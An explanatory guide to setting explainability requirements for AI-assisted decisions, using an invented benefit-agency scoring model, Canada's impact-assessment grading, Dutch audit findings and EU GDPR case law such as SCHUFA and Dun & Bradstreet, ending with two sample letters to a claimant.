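# Choosing explainability requirements for decisions made with AI

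## What it means to explain a decision made with AI

Benefit agencies, banks, hospitals, employers and courts use computer systems to sort applications, score risks and draft assessments. An *AI-assisted decision* is one that uses the output of such a system, whether a person or the system makes the final decision. "AI" here includes fairly simple statistical scoring as well as chatbots, because the people affected have much the same questions about both. An *explainability requirement* is a rule, set before a system is used, about what someone must later be able to learn about decisions made with it.

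A rule that requires organisations to explain decisions made with AI is easy to write badly, because "explain" can mean several things and an organisation can do one of them well while failing at the rest. For example, an agency that publishes its software may still be unable to tell a claimant why her payment stopped, or may give her a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

### An invented benefit agency

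The agency in this example and its figures are fictional. It handles 40,000 claims a year. A model scores each claim from three facts on file: how many times the claimant reported a change of circumstances late, whether her declared income differs from the income in tax records (1 if it does, 0 if not), and how many times she changed address.

z = −3.0 + 1.2 × (late reports) + 0.8 × (income mismatch) + 0.5 × (address changes)

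The model then turns z into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z), where e is a constant of about 2.718. The agency reads the result as the chance that the claim contains an error. If the probability is 0.40 or higher, the system flags the claim for an officer, who examines the file and decides what happens to the payment.

One claimant has two late reports, an income mismatch and no address change. Her z is −3.0 + 2.4 + 0.8 = 0.2, which gives a probability of 0.55, so the system flags her claim. With one late report instead of two, the probability would have been 0.27 and no officer would have looked at it. If the model's estimates are accurate, 45 out of every 100 claims with her score contain no error, so the flag is not a finding against her.

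The formula is a logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, and real agencies use larger versions of it. The French family-benefit offices (Caf), which pay 13.8 million households, have used a new model since January 2026 to estimate the risk that a file contains an overpayment of at least 600 euros lasting at least six months. Officers use the estimates to choose which files to check. According to Caf's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining Données entrantes » 2026*, the designers picked logistic regression because people can read it. The basic version has 17 variables, while the invented agency's formula has three. The previous model led to 166,000 checks in 2024, under 1 per cent of all Caf's checks.

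### Five things people mean by "explain"

*Traceability* is the ability to show which data went in, which version of the system ran, what came out and what people did next. *Outlining Traceability* (2021) extends the term to cover how and why the system was built. Suppose the log shows what happened in the claimant's case by recording her three inputs, the version number, the score of 0.55 and the officer's name. If the supplier keeps the formula secret and has since deleted that version, nobody at the agency can explain the score or reproduce it. Traceability is still useful on its own. The European Union's expert group on AI accepted that explaining a particular output is not always possible, and *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) treats traceability as the minimum in those cases.

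*Explanation* concerns why the output arose. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) defines explaining as informing someone about what actually happened in the decision process. A *case explanation* does this for one decision. For example, two late reports added 2.4 to the claimant's score and the mismatch added 0.8, which together put her over the threshold. A *system account* covers what the system is for, how it works in general, how well it performs and who is accountable for it. *What goes into an explanation?*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), similarly distinguishes "outcome-based" from "process-based" explanations. An officer who knows the formula could give a true case explanation over the telephone, but if the agency stores and publishes nothing, the claimant would have no way to check it.

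Even an accurate explanation of the score may miss the fault. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) point out in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* that problems often begin outside the model, in its purpose or in the assumptions of the people who use it. If the tax figure was a month out of date, the claimant's mismatch was an accident of timing, but the arithmetic would not show that.

*Justification* means showing that the decision was lawful and sensible. Tajouri and colleagues use a loan refusal to show how this differs from explanation. "Your income is below the threshold" explains the refusal, but the applicant can still ask who set the threshold at that level, and why. To answer, the lender has to defend its credit policy. The invented agency would have to defend the 0.40 line and its use of late reports as a warning sign. But a particular decision can be justified even when everything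 else is missing. If the officer finds from bank statements that the claimant received too much, and the law requires a correction, then correcting the payment is right even if the agency has lost all record of the flag that led to it.

Some philosophers would put justification first. Muralidharan and Savulescu argue that fairness, trust and the ability to contest a decision depend less on seeing inside an algorithm than on understanding why its decision is correct. That seems right about what most people want to know, but a justification can persuade without being the real reason. Tajouri and colleagues imagine a company whose software rejects every job applicant from outside one affluent neighbourhood, which the company justifies as support for the local economy. Someone who hears only this justification cannot tell that the address may be a proxy for wealth or ethnicity. Knowing the actual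 rule would let them check whether applicants from equally close but poorer districts ever got past the software. An account written long after the decision may be accurate, but Brandes (2026) observes in *Record Sufficiency* that a reader cannot tell it apart from a rationalisation.

*Reproducibility* is getting the same output again. The usual test is a *replay*, in which someone runs the recorded inputs through the recorded version of the system and compares the results. A supplier's sealed program might return 0.55 every time anyone types in the claimant's three numbers, with no reason attached and no log of the original run. That is good evidence of consistency but little evidence of quality, since a bad formula repeats its mistakes. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about what it calls procedural regularity, the consistent use of announced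 rules, which does not guarantee that the rules are good policy. A replay also doesn't cover the human part of the decision. Brandes wants the record to state which elements, such as a reviewer's judgment, nobody can repeat.

*Transparency* is openness about the system. The invented agency could publish its formula and still have no record of the numbers it used for this claimant. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. Most people cannot read code, and if a system learned its rule from data, the code contains the learning method but not the rule. A person may also doubt that the agency applied the published rule to her. Openness also has drawbacks, since tax cheats can study a published audit rule.

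The French case shows that publishing and explaining a model may not settle the argument over it. In the minutes of its ethics committee, Caf (2025) describes the regression as relatively simple and entirely explainable, and on 15 January 2026 the national fund published the source code. The fund also justified its choice of variables. Its designers kept a sensitive variable only where benefit law could account for a link with overpayments, so they dropped the claimant's sex and address, and they removed nationality outright. A coalition that has been suing over the algorithm since October 2024 welcomed the code in a statement on the website of ENAR, the European Network Against Racism, but said that transparency alone is not enough. It objects that the scoring singles out the most disadvantaged people, which is a dispute about justification that publishing more code would not resolve.

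Official documents define transparency, explainability and interpretability differently. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, uses transparency for "what happened", explainability for "how" and interpretability for "why". An agency and its supplier can therefore understand a requirement for a "transparent" or "explainable" system differently. It is safer to write the requirement as a question that somebody must be able to answer.

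### Who asks, and what they want to know

Different people ask those questions. Cobbe and colleagues adopt the accountability scholar Mark Bovens's idea that an account is always owed to a particular forum, and that what makes it useful depends on the forum. The forums Bovens lists are elected representatives, courts, auditors and regulators, professional peers, and civil society and individuals. Most requirements can be set by considering four audiences. The officer who receives the flag also needs information, but as a participant in the decision.

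The person affected wants to know why she got this decision and what she can do about it. She needs a case explanation in ordinary language, and some laws entitle her to one. The claimant needs to know that the agency counted two late reports, because one of them may be a mistake, but she doesn't need to know about the number e.

An auditor asks whether the evidence shows that the agency did what it was supposed to do, in this case and across all 40,000. The auditor needs to look across cases because some faults can't be seen in a single one. As Kroll and colleagues note, nobody can examine a rule for discrimination without comparing people, so the claimant could not learn from even an excellent explanation of her score whether the agency flags one group more than another. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) separates auditability from explainability because an outsider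 with documentation, traceable data and access to logs can test a system against a standard even when nobody fully understands its inner workings.

A minister has to answer for the system in public, and asks what it is doing in the minister's name, whether it is working, and who is responsible if it goes wrong. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative member of the UK Parliament, asked the welfare department how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion of the referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as age, sex and race. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave none of the figures he had asked for. The word "directly" leaves open whether a model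 helps to pick claims at an earlier stage. A minister in charge of the invented agency could truthfully give the same reply, since its model only flags claims and an officer takes them further.

The public asks what the system is for, whom it affects and whether the agency should be using it. Cobbe and colleagues doubt that many people want to study a model's workings. They think people care about the purpose and results of the whole process, which people often have no choice about entering. They also warn that an organisation can obscure a system by releasing too much information, or by releasing it in a form readers cannot use.

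### How three kinds of system reach an output

What an agency can tell these people depends on the technology. According to *Transparency and explainability*, the Australian Government's guidance for its own agencies, simple models with clear parameters are relatively easy to explain, but most AI systems are not like that.

A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote, such as "if a claim has two or more late reports and an income mismatch, flag it." The computer tests each condition and acts on the rules whose conditions hold. The trace is the list of rules that applied. When the list is short, it already explains the decision, because whoever wrote each rule can say what it was for. But Kroll and colleagues report that even experts struggle to predict from source code what a program will do, and a benefits system with thousands of interacting rules can be harder to follow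 than the invented agency's one-line formula.

A statistical model derives its rule from past cases. Staff at the invented agency chose the three inputs, but a fitting procedure set the weight of 1.2 by looking for the weights that best matched the errors in earlier claims. Anyone can still redo the sum on paper, but it doesn't explain why a late report should count one and a half times as much as an income mismatch. To explain that, one has to go back to the earlier claims and ask how the agency came to check those and not others. (Caf built its model on 12,000 files drawn at random, so that past suspicions would not shape the new scores.) With larger models, even redoing the sum on paper is impractical. HART, a risk tool for police in Durham, England, combined hundreds of decision trees, each a branching series of tests, with nearly 4.5 million decision points between them. *Machine Decisions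 and Human Consequences* (2018) judges it unfeasible for a person to search through those for an explanation.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, contains billions of weights that it learned mainly from text. Given a claimant's file and an instruction to assess it, the model splits the text into small units called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the assessment is complete. No single weight represents "late reports". An agency can keep a full account of what happened by recording the instruction, file, version, settings and output, but still be unable to read a reason in any of it. Running the file again is also less dependable, because many systems pick tokens partly at random and can produce a different assessment from the same file.

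A language model asked for its reasons will give some, but it generates them in the same way as the rest of its text, and they may sound plausible without reflecting what drove the assessment. Quotations from the file help only to a limited extent. In *When AI Should Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated job interviews, software checked whether the passages cited in support of each assessment appeared in the candidate's answer. It flagged a problem with just six of 648 assessments, but the paper cautions that a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant, ambiguous or too weak to support the conclusion. A language model at the invented agency might accurately quote "I started the new job in March" from the claimant's letter and still wrongly conclude that she had hidden the income.

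## Grading the decision: how much explanation it calls for

The first choice in setting explainability requirements is how strict to be, because some decisions need more explanation than others. A spam filter and a benefit-fraud model may use the same kind of statistics, but nobody needs a written explanation for a misfiled advertisement. One common method is to give the decision an *impact level*, a grade for the harm it can do, and to attach a set of requirements to each grade. Canadian administrative law already works on this principle. According to the definition of procedural fairness in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the law requires more of it as a decision becomes more significant for someone's rights and interests.

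### What makes a decision need more explanation

Severity is how much a person stands to lose, and reversibility is whether anyone can undo the loss afterwards. The two often go together, but not always. If the invented benefit agency wrongly suspends a claimant's payment for three weeks, it can repay all the money, and its accounts will no longer show the mistake. But if she lost her flat in the meantime, the repayment won't get it back. An agency should grade a decision by what happens to the person, and use the higher grade where severity and reversibility point to different ones.

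A high number of cases is a reason for a better system account and more checking across cases, but not for a fuller explanation to each claimant. A fault that affects 1 per cent of 40,000 claims harms 400 people, each of whom sees only her own case.

A decision also calls for more explanation when the law leaves more to discretion. If regulations limit a programme to people aged 18 or over, the explanation for a refusal needs to give only the rule and the date of birth on file. If the law lets an officer decide whether a claimant had a good reason for reporting a change late, the claimant needs to know how the agency judged her reason and whether a score influenced that judgment, because she can't work that out from the statute.

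A right of appeal may justify a lower grade because it makes errors easier to correct. But an appeal is only useful to someone who knows what to challenge before the deadline, so an agency that relies on appeals has to give case explanations good enough to use in one. Where the law allows no appeal, the agency should explain the decision before it takes effect, while the person can still correct the facts.

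### What the output does

The Canadian government's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers any system that assists or replaces human judgment in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. An agency's system can therefore be covered even if an officer signs every letter. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes systems that only show the officer a score or a summary along the way.

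When a system decides alone, every refusal needs a case explanation, because no officer can give the reason later. The agency also needs an *audit trail*, the stored record that makes the decision traceable. The person refused needs a way to have the decision reopened.

When the system only makes a recommendation, the explanation should include the same things, plus what the officer did with the recommendation. A claimant who reads "The system recommended refusal and the officer agreed" can't tell whether anyone looked at her evidence. How well officers review recommendations in practice is a separate problem, but an agency should not get a lower grade just because someone has to approve them.

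Rankings are harder to grade because the explanation they call for depends on whether the person loses anything by being placed low. If 40 candidates get interviews and a CV-screening tool puts someone 41st, the ranking has the effect of a refusal, whatever the employer calls it. She needs to know which criteria counted against her and where the cutoff was. If a ranking only sets the order in which staff open files, and everyone gets an answer within the normal time, a system account is enough.

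The invented agency's model, like the French one, only selects cases for a closer look. Selection can still be a burden, and Canada counts the launch of an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision. But a case explanation for every flag would be excessive when the officer glances at the file, finds nothing and leaves the payment alone, and it could teach dishonest claimants how to avoid the next flag. A reasonable rule is that the agency owes the claimant a case explanation once the check burdens her, such as through a suspended payment, a demand for documents or a reduced award. The agency should tell her in that explanation that a model picked her file. For the flags that lead nowhere, the agency still needs an audit trail and regular comparisons between groups, because the people affected will never know they have anything to complain about.

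According to the Canadian guide, the directive covers a summary that officers use to judge eligibility, even though summaries look harmless. An officer who reads only the summary will miss whatever the software left out. The agency should keep the summary with the file, let the officer open the original documents, and explain the decision using the facts the officer relied on.

An agency can omit a case explanation in three situations. The first is when the output affects nobody's rights, as with a spam filter or a chatbot that directs people to government websites. The second is when the person received everything she asked for, which excludes claims granted only in part. The third is when the system applies a fixed legal rule or a published price formula. The agency can then give the usual reasons for the decision without explaining the software, but those reasons should still state the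 fact that the system used, because a program can apply a clear rule to the wrong date of birth. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exception. According to a passage quoted in datenrecht.ch's *Entwurf der Leitlinien zur Einstufung von Hochrisiko-KI-Systemen*, a system in a listed sensitive area may pose no significant risk if it does not materially influence the decision.

### How Canada turns these factors into a grade

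Canada has the best-known working example of a graded scheme. Its directive took effect in April 2019 and covers about 97 federal institutions, but not the Canada Revenue Agency. The government amended it on 24 June 2025 after a fourth review, partly to increase transparency about systems and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, gives the same deadline.

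A department finds its impact level by filling in an online questionnaire, which the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes in detail. It has 65 questions about risk, and the answers can add up to 169 points:

- data: 16 questions, up to 55 points
- impact on people, the economy and the environment: 20 questions, up to 52 points
- the project, including the reasons for automating: 10 questions, up to 22 points
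- the system: 9 questions, up to 17 points
- the algorithm, including whether it can explain its outputs: 9 questions, up to 15 points
- the type of decision: 1 question, up to 8 points

The total is the raw impact score. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks. Consultation accounts for 10 of those points, and the other 67 are for measures such as data testing, privacy protection, audit trails and a process for challenging decisions.

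The tool deducts 15 per cent from the raw score only if the department earns at least 80 per cent of the mitigation points. It then converts the result to a percentage of the maximum and assigns a level: I for 0 to 25 per cent, II for 26 to 50, III for 51 to 75, and IV for 76 to 100. The department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and publishes the final version.

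The table shows the requirements for each level. Its wording comes from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments. The section numbers have changed since that draft, so a department should check the details against the directive in force.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
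| **Notice** | Plain-language notice in every service channel | As Level I | As Level I, and the notice directs people to the published system account | As Level III |
| **Explanation** | Published system account | Also a case explanation with every denial of a benefit or service and every regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| **Peer review** | None | At least one outside expert; department publishes the review or a summary | As Level II | At least two experts |
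| **Human involvement** | System may decide alone; staff check its quality and can override it | As Level I | A person reviews the output and makes the final decision | As Level III |
| **Approval** | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head, the department's most senior official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

The least certain entry is who approves a Level II system. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, a guide from a digital consultancy, assigns this approval to the deputy minister, one rank higher than the draft does. The older text from 2023 required less at the lower levels. Level I systems needed no public notice, and systems at Levels I and II needed no senior approval.

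The explanation a person receives about her own case changes only once, between Level I and Level II. At Level I, the department publishes a general account of the system's role, data and criteria, the principal factors behind a decision and the results of any audits. From Level II upwards, someone who loses a benefit must also receive the principal factors in her case, which might include the weights, and an account of how officers used the output. The invented agency's claimant would learn what put her over the threshold and what the officer then found. The higher levels add people who check the decision and people who answer for it, but her explanation would be the same even at Level IV.

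### A worked score

Suppose that the invented agency, now working under the Canadian rules, wants its model to suspend payments without waiting for an officer. Its answers give a raw score of 92:

92 ÷ 169 = 54 per cent, which is Level III

At Level III a person has to make the final decision, so the plan fails. The agency then answers the mitigation questions and earns 62 of the 77 points, or 80.5 per cent. That is just enough for the deduction:

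92 × 0.85 = 78.2, and 78.2 ÷ 169 = 46 per cent, which is Level II

The model may now suspend payments by itself.

This result has some merit. The deduction rewards a department for testing its data and setting up an appeal process early, when changes are easy to make. The deduction is also modest, since no amount of mitigation could bring a raw score of 92 down to Level I. The claimant would still receive notice and a case explanation, an outside expert would still review the system, and staff could still override it.

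Even so, the result looks wrong. Good data and careful testing make a wrongful suspension less likely but no less harmful to the claimant, and the reason for having a person decide is to catch the errors that remain. The outcome also depends on a single point, because the threshold is 80 per cent of 77, or 61.6. An agency with 62 points gets the whole deduction, and an agency with 61 gets none. Since measures other than consultation can earn up to 67 points, the agency could score nothing for consultation and still qualify.

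At lower scores, the deduction can remove the requirement to explain individual decisions. A raw score of 48 is 28 per cent, which is Level II. The deduction reduces it to 40.8, or 24 per cent, which is Level I, where the directive requires neither an individual explanation nor a peer review. An agency earns mitigation credit for having the system produce reasons, so it could escape the duty to give reasons partly by promising to give them. Other laws may still require it to give reasons, and the directive leaves those obligations in place.

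The government's page on the tool states that carrying out the measures required at a given level does not change that level. This is still compatible with the deduction, because a department that adopts the measures keeps its level until it completes a new assessment, which can count them.

A more basic weakness is that the tool adds all the scores together. A system with the maximum score for impact and for type of decision, and zero for everything else, would have 60 points out of 169. That is 36 per cent, which puts it at Level II even though its effects are the worst the questionnaire can register. No real system would score zero on all the other questions, but the example shows how simple technology and tidy data can offset severe harm. Data questions also carry slightly more weight than impact questions, and the reason is not obvious. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA)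 in the AI Act* (2024) criticises the Canadian method for not explaining the criteria behind its different scoring ranges. It also objects that one question combines equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, so a department has to give one answer for all four.

An agency that borrows the Canadian method could fix most of these problems with two changes. First, it could use only the raw score to determine whether a person must make the decision and whether the claimant gets an explanation of their case. Good mitigation would then reduce only internal requirements, such as how senior the approver must be. Second, it could set a minimum level for systems that could cause severe or irreversible harm, whatever their total score. A system that can cut off someone's income might start at Level III even if its data are excellent.

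### When organisations grade themselves

This grading assumes honest answers, but the department that wants the system fills in the questionnaire. A low grade spares it a peer review, a senior signature and the staff time needed for human decisions. The instructions also tell a department that doesn't know an answer to select the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a measure it can't confirm, but on risk questions not knowing an answer lowers the grade. If the invented agency could not answer risk questions worth eight of its 92 points, its raw score would fall to 84, just under 50 per cent, and it would reach Level II without any mitigation.

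In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, the country's independent public auditor, concluded that government organisations have an incentive to classify their own AI systems as low risk, because high-risk systems will have to meet additional conditions under EU law. It had surveyed 70 organisations, which reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used. The organisations classified most of these systems as "minimal risk". They said they had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the 433, and only 5 per cent appeared in the public algorithm register.

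The survey shows that the organisations had little basis for their grades. An organisation that hasn't weighed a system's risks can't know that they are minimal, and for 35 per cent of the systems in use, nobody knew whether the system was meeting expectations. This doesn't show that the organisations graded dishonestly. About two-thirds of the systems mainly improved internal processes, for example by turning speech into text, and many of those probably deserved a low grade. Of the 433 systems, 167 were still experimental, and some of these may also be internal tools.

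Canada's main safeguard is peer review. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells reviewers to start by checking the department's answers against its documents to confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them, and their report must state whether the level is right. This is a serious check, but it only starts at Level II, so a department that wrongly rates its system at Level I avoids the review that would have found the mistake. The department also chooses the reviewers and may pay them, although the guide treats payment as a possible conflict of interest and recommends experts from outside the department.

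Publishing assessments helps when systems escape peer review, because outsiders can then challenge the results. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning tool that helps staff prioritise active claims gives it a raw score of 30 and Level I. Under the rules listed there, the tool needed no public notice and no peer review. A reader can ask whether claims outside the priority group wait longer, and whether the department counted that delay as a harm. The Canadian public works department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* puts an AI assistant for clearing a backlog of pay cases at Level II. Comparing scores from different years is riskier, because the government has revised the criteria and the scoring, as Kaye (2024) recounts in *AI Governance on the Ground*.

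The 2024 draft added two duties that apply at every level. An assistant deputy minister must approve even a Level I system, and before launch a senior official must send the Treasury Board Secretariat a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent. Officials who have signed their names have more to lose from a careless grade. But sending a summary doesn't mean that anyone inspects the system, and Button lists the lack of independent enforcement among the limitations that reviews of the directive have found. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's public register of AI systems, also notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutional incentives and on how organisations carry them out.

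Stronger remedies should focus on the lowest grade, where nobody else checks the grading. A central body or public auditor could draw a random sample of Level I systems each year and regrade them from the documents. The rules could also set a minimum level for certain decisions, which would leave less room for dispute than 65 weighted questions. For example, any system that influences whether someone receives a benefit could start at Level II, and the agency would have to persuade an outsider before lowering it. Some misgrading may come from confusion, which is easier to fix. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, recalled in testimony on openparliament.ca that departments had looked for the standard they were supposed to meet, but nobody had developed one. A set of worked examples with agreed grades would have helped them.

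### Whether to grade at all

There is a case for abandoning grades and explaining every decision to the same standard. A person who loses a small allowance has as much claim to know why as a person who loses a large one, because the agency owes a reason to anyone subject to its power. The agency is also a poor judge of what counts as small, because it grades the typical case, and forty euros a month that most claimants would hardly miss may be one family's food budget. Harm is also hard to predict, so the grade rests on guesses made before anyone has used the system. Finally, staff who argue over whether a project scores 50 or 51 per cent could spend that time writing explanations.

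The usual reply is that requirements should be proportionate to the risk. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2026), advises formal and fail-safe human oversight for high-risk processing and lighter arrangements where the risk is lower. Peer review and human decisions require money and skilled staff. An agency that had to provide them for every automatic acknowledgement of a letter would have fewer people left for cases where an error could make someone lose their home. Uniform requirements also tend to fall to what the busiest office can manage, such as a standard paragraph sent to everyone, which explains very little.

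This reply works well for the checks around a decision but less well for the reason given to the person. Explaining a simple refusal takes little work if the agency planned for it, and without an explanation the person can't tell whether the agency has her facts right. The EDPS also wants organisations to define and document their oversight however low the risk. Canada already has duties that apply at every level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and telling people how to challenge a decision. But its directive is weak at Level I, where it doesn't require an individual explanation for a refusal.

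An agency writing its own requirements can avoid that gap by giving a case explanation to everyone a decision leaves worse off, whatever the decision's grade. The grade would then determine how detailed the audit trail is, how many outsiders test the system, who approves it, and whether a person has to make the decision.

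## What the person affected must be told

An agency that gives a case explanation to everyone a decision leaves worse off does more than the law usually requires. European law gives people a right to an explanation of only some decisions, depending largely on how much of the decision a machine made. An agency's own requirements can exceed this legal minimum but can't fall below it.

### When the GDPR requires an explanation

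Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Lawyers call this a *solely automated decision*. An organisation may still take one if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, as a benefit agency normally would, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

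Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the data it holds about them. If the organisation has taken a solely automated decision about them, Article 15(1)(h) also lets them ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organisations to provide this information about automated decisions without waiting for a request. None of these articles contains the word "explanation", which appears in recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that guide interpretation but create no rights by themselves, so lawyers could argue over whether a right to an explanation existed. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has since answered that question in two cases about credit scores.

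### When a score counts as the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) is usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit information agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to banks. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. According to Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR*, a law firm's commentary, if only the bank had been treated as making an automated decision, SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no information about the logic behind her score, and the bank could not have supplied it because lenders generally don't have it.

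The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the organisation receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when making, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, stresses that the outcome rested on this factual finding. The law firm Michalsons reports that the case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether an exemption in national law allowed this kind of scoring.

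An organisation therefore has to count how often its staff depart from the score to know whether Article 22 applies, because who signs the letter doesn't settle the question. SCHUFA concerned a score that one company produced and another used. The Court did not rule on an agency that does both, but its reasoning seems to fit that case too. If the invented benefit agency's officers suspended payments after nearly every flag, it would be hard to argue that the officers were making the decisions.

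### What the explanation must contain

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment to her. The company went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it from telling her more than it already had.

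The company had sent CK only a score and a statement that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score showed that her credit standing was very good, which made the refusal puzzling. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that the company had broken Article 15(1)(h), and the ruling became final. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce it. The city refused, saying the company had met its obligation, although the company had given her nothing new since the ruling.

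The Vienna court that heard CK's challenge appointed an expert to work out what the company owed her. The expert's minimum was long:

- the personal data that went into each factor
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value
- a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

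With all this information, a specialist could recalculate the score and check whether the company was telling the truth. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether Article 15(1)(h) required the company to disclose that much.

The CJEU ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process works and of its result. The organisation must explain, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form, "the procedure and principles actually ..." in using the person's data to reach the result. The person must be able to understand which of their data the organisation used. The organisation must give this explanation even if the system is complex.

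The words "actually applied" rule out both a general description of how credit scoring works and an idealized account of how the company profiled CK. If the profiling differed from the "equal weighting" the company had described to her, the company had to explain the difference.

The Court also ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step in the process is sufficient, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It reasoned that a person needs the explanation to give her view and contest the decision. Most people can't tell from an equation what to object to, and a list of every computing step hides the one fact worth disputing among hundreds of others.

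For profiling like CK's, the Court suggested that telling the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result might be enough. This is a *counterfactual explanation*, a statement of what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. The Court left the Vienna court to decide whether such an explanation would be enough in CK's case.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list. CK can check her personal data through the ordinary right of access, which also covers the credit profile the company created about her. But the Court did not require the company to give her enough information to recalculate the score, so she has to take the company's explanation of the logic partly on trust. The judgment does not stop an organisation from attaching the formula for readers who want it.

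### When the organisation pleads a trade secret

In EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would endanger a business secret.

The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person affected may see. It may order full or partial disclosure, but it should not leave the person with no information.

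An agency must still explain its decisions when its software supplier keeps the formula secret, and it may have to give a judge material it doesn't have. The contract should therefore require the supplier to give the agency whatever it needs to explain individual cases, and to disclose the rest to a regulator or court on request.

### Two letters to the claimant

Assume that a statute now authorises the invented agency to let its model suspend payments with no officer involved, so that Article 22 applies. The claimant from the earlier example, whose score is over the threshold, asks why her payment has stopped. The agency could send her this:

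> Thank you for your enquiry. An automated system assessed your claim using the formula z = −3.0 + 1.2L + 0.8M + 0.5A, where L is late reports, M is income mismatch and A is address changes. It then converted z into a probability using 1/(1 + e^−z), which gave 0.55. We have suspended your payment because this is above our threshold of 0.40. The system weighs all factors objectively and treats every claimant the same way.

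Every figure in the letter is correct, but the letter fails the Dun & Bradstreet test because it gives her a formula without the facts that went into it. She couldn't work out those facts herself, because two late reports and a mismatch produce the same score, 0.55, as one late report, no mismatch and four changes of address. The letter's last sentence is as uninformative as "equal weighting". She also doesn't learn what she could do about the suspension.

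The agency could send this instead:

> We suspended your payment on 2 September. A computer system made this decision, and no member of staff looked at your claim first. The system estimates how likely a claim is to contain an error. It has not found that you did anything wrong or that we paid you too much. It used facts about when you reported changes, your income and your address. You started a new job on 3 March but told us on 28 April, and your rent changed on 1 June but you told us on 20 July. You declared an income of 1,150 euros for May, but the tax office's figure is 1,310 euros. Your address did not count against you because you have not moved. In past claims, payment errors were more common when people reported changes late or when the income figures differed. A late report counts for more than a difference in income. Together, these facts put your claim over the level at which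 the system suspends payments. If you had reported either change on time, or if the two income figures had matched, the system would not have suspended your payment. You can ask an officer to look at your case by replying to this letter by 2 October. In your reply, you can tell us if any of these facts is wrong or if you had a good reason for reporting late, and include any evidence, such as payslips. The officer can restart your payment.

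This letter passes. It identifies the data and describes in ordinary words how the system used them. The counterfactual is also true of this model. Removing one late report brings her score below the threshold, and so does removing the mismatch, which leaves 0.35. So she knows that correcting a single fact would be enough. She might remember phoning about the job in March, or notice that the tax office's figure includes holiday pay from April.

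The agency can write such a letter easily because its model has only three inputs. With a less readable model, it is harder to be sure that the stated reasons are the real ones, because their accuracy depends on the explanation method. Under the judgment, the agency is still responsible for solving that problem.

It would also be better to send the letter with the suspension. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to answer a request for information, so a claimant who has to ask first could use up most of her time to object waiting for the answer.

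### How the United Kingdom's rules differ

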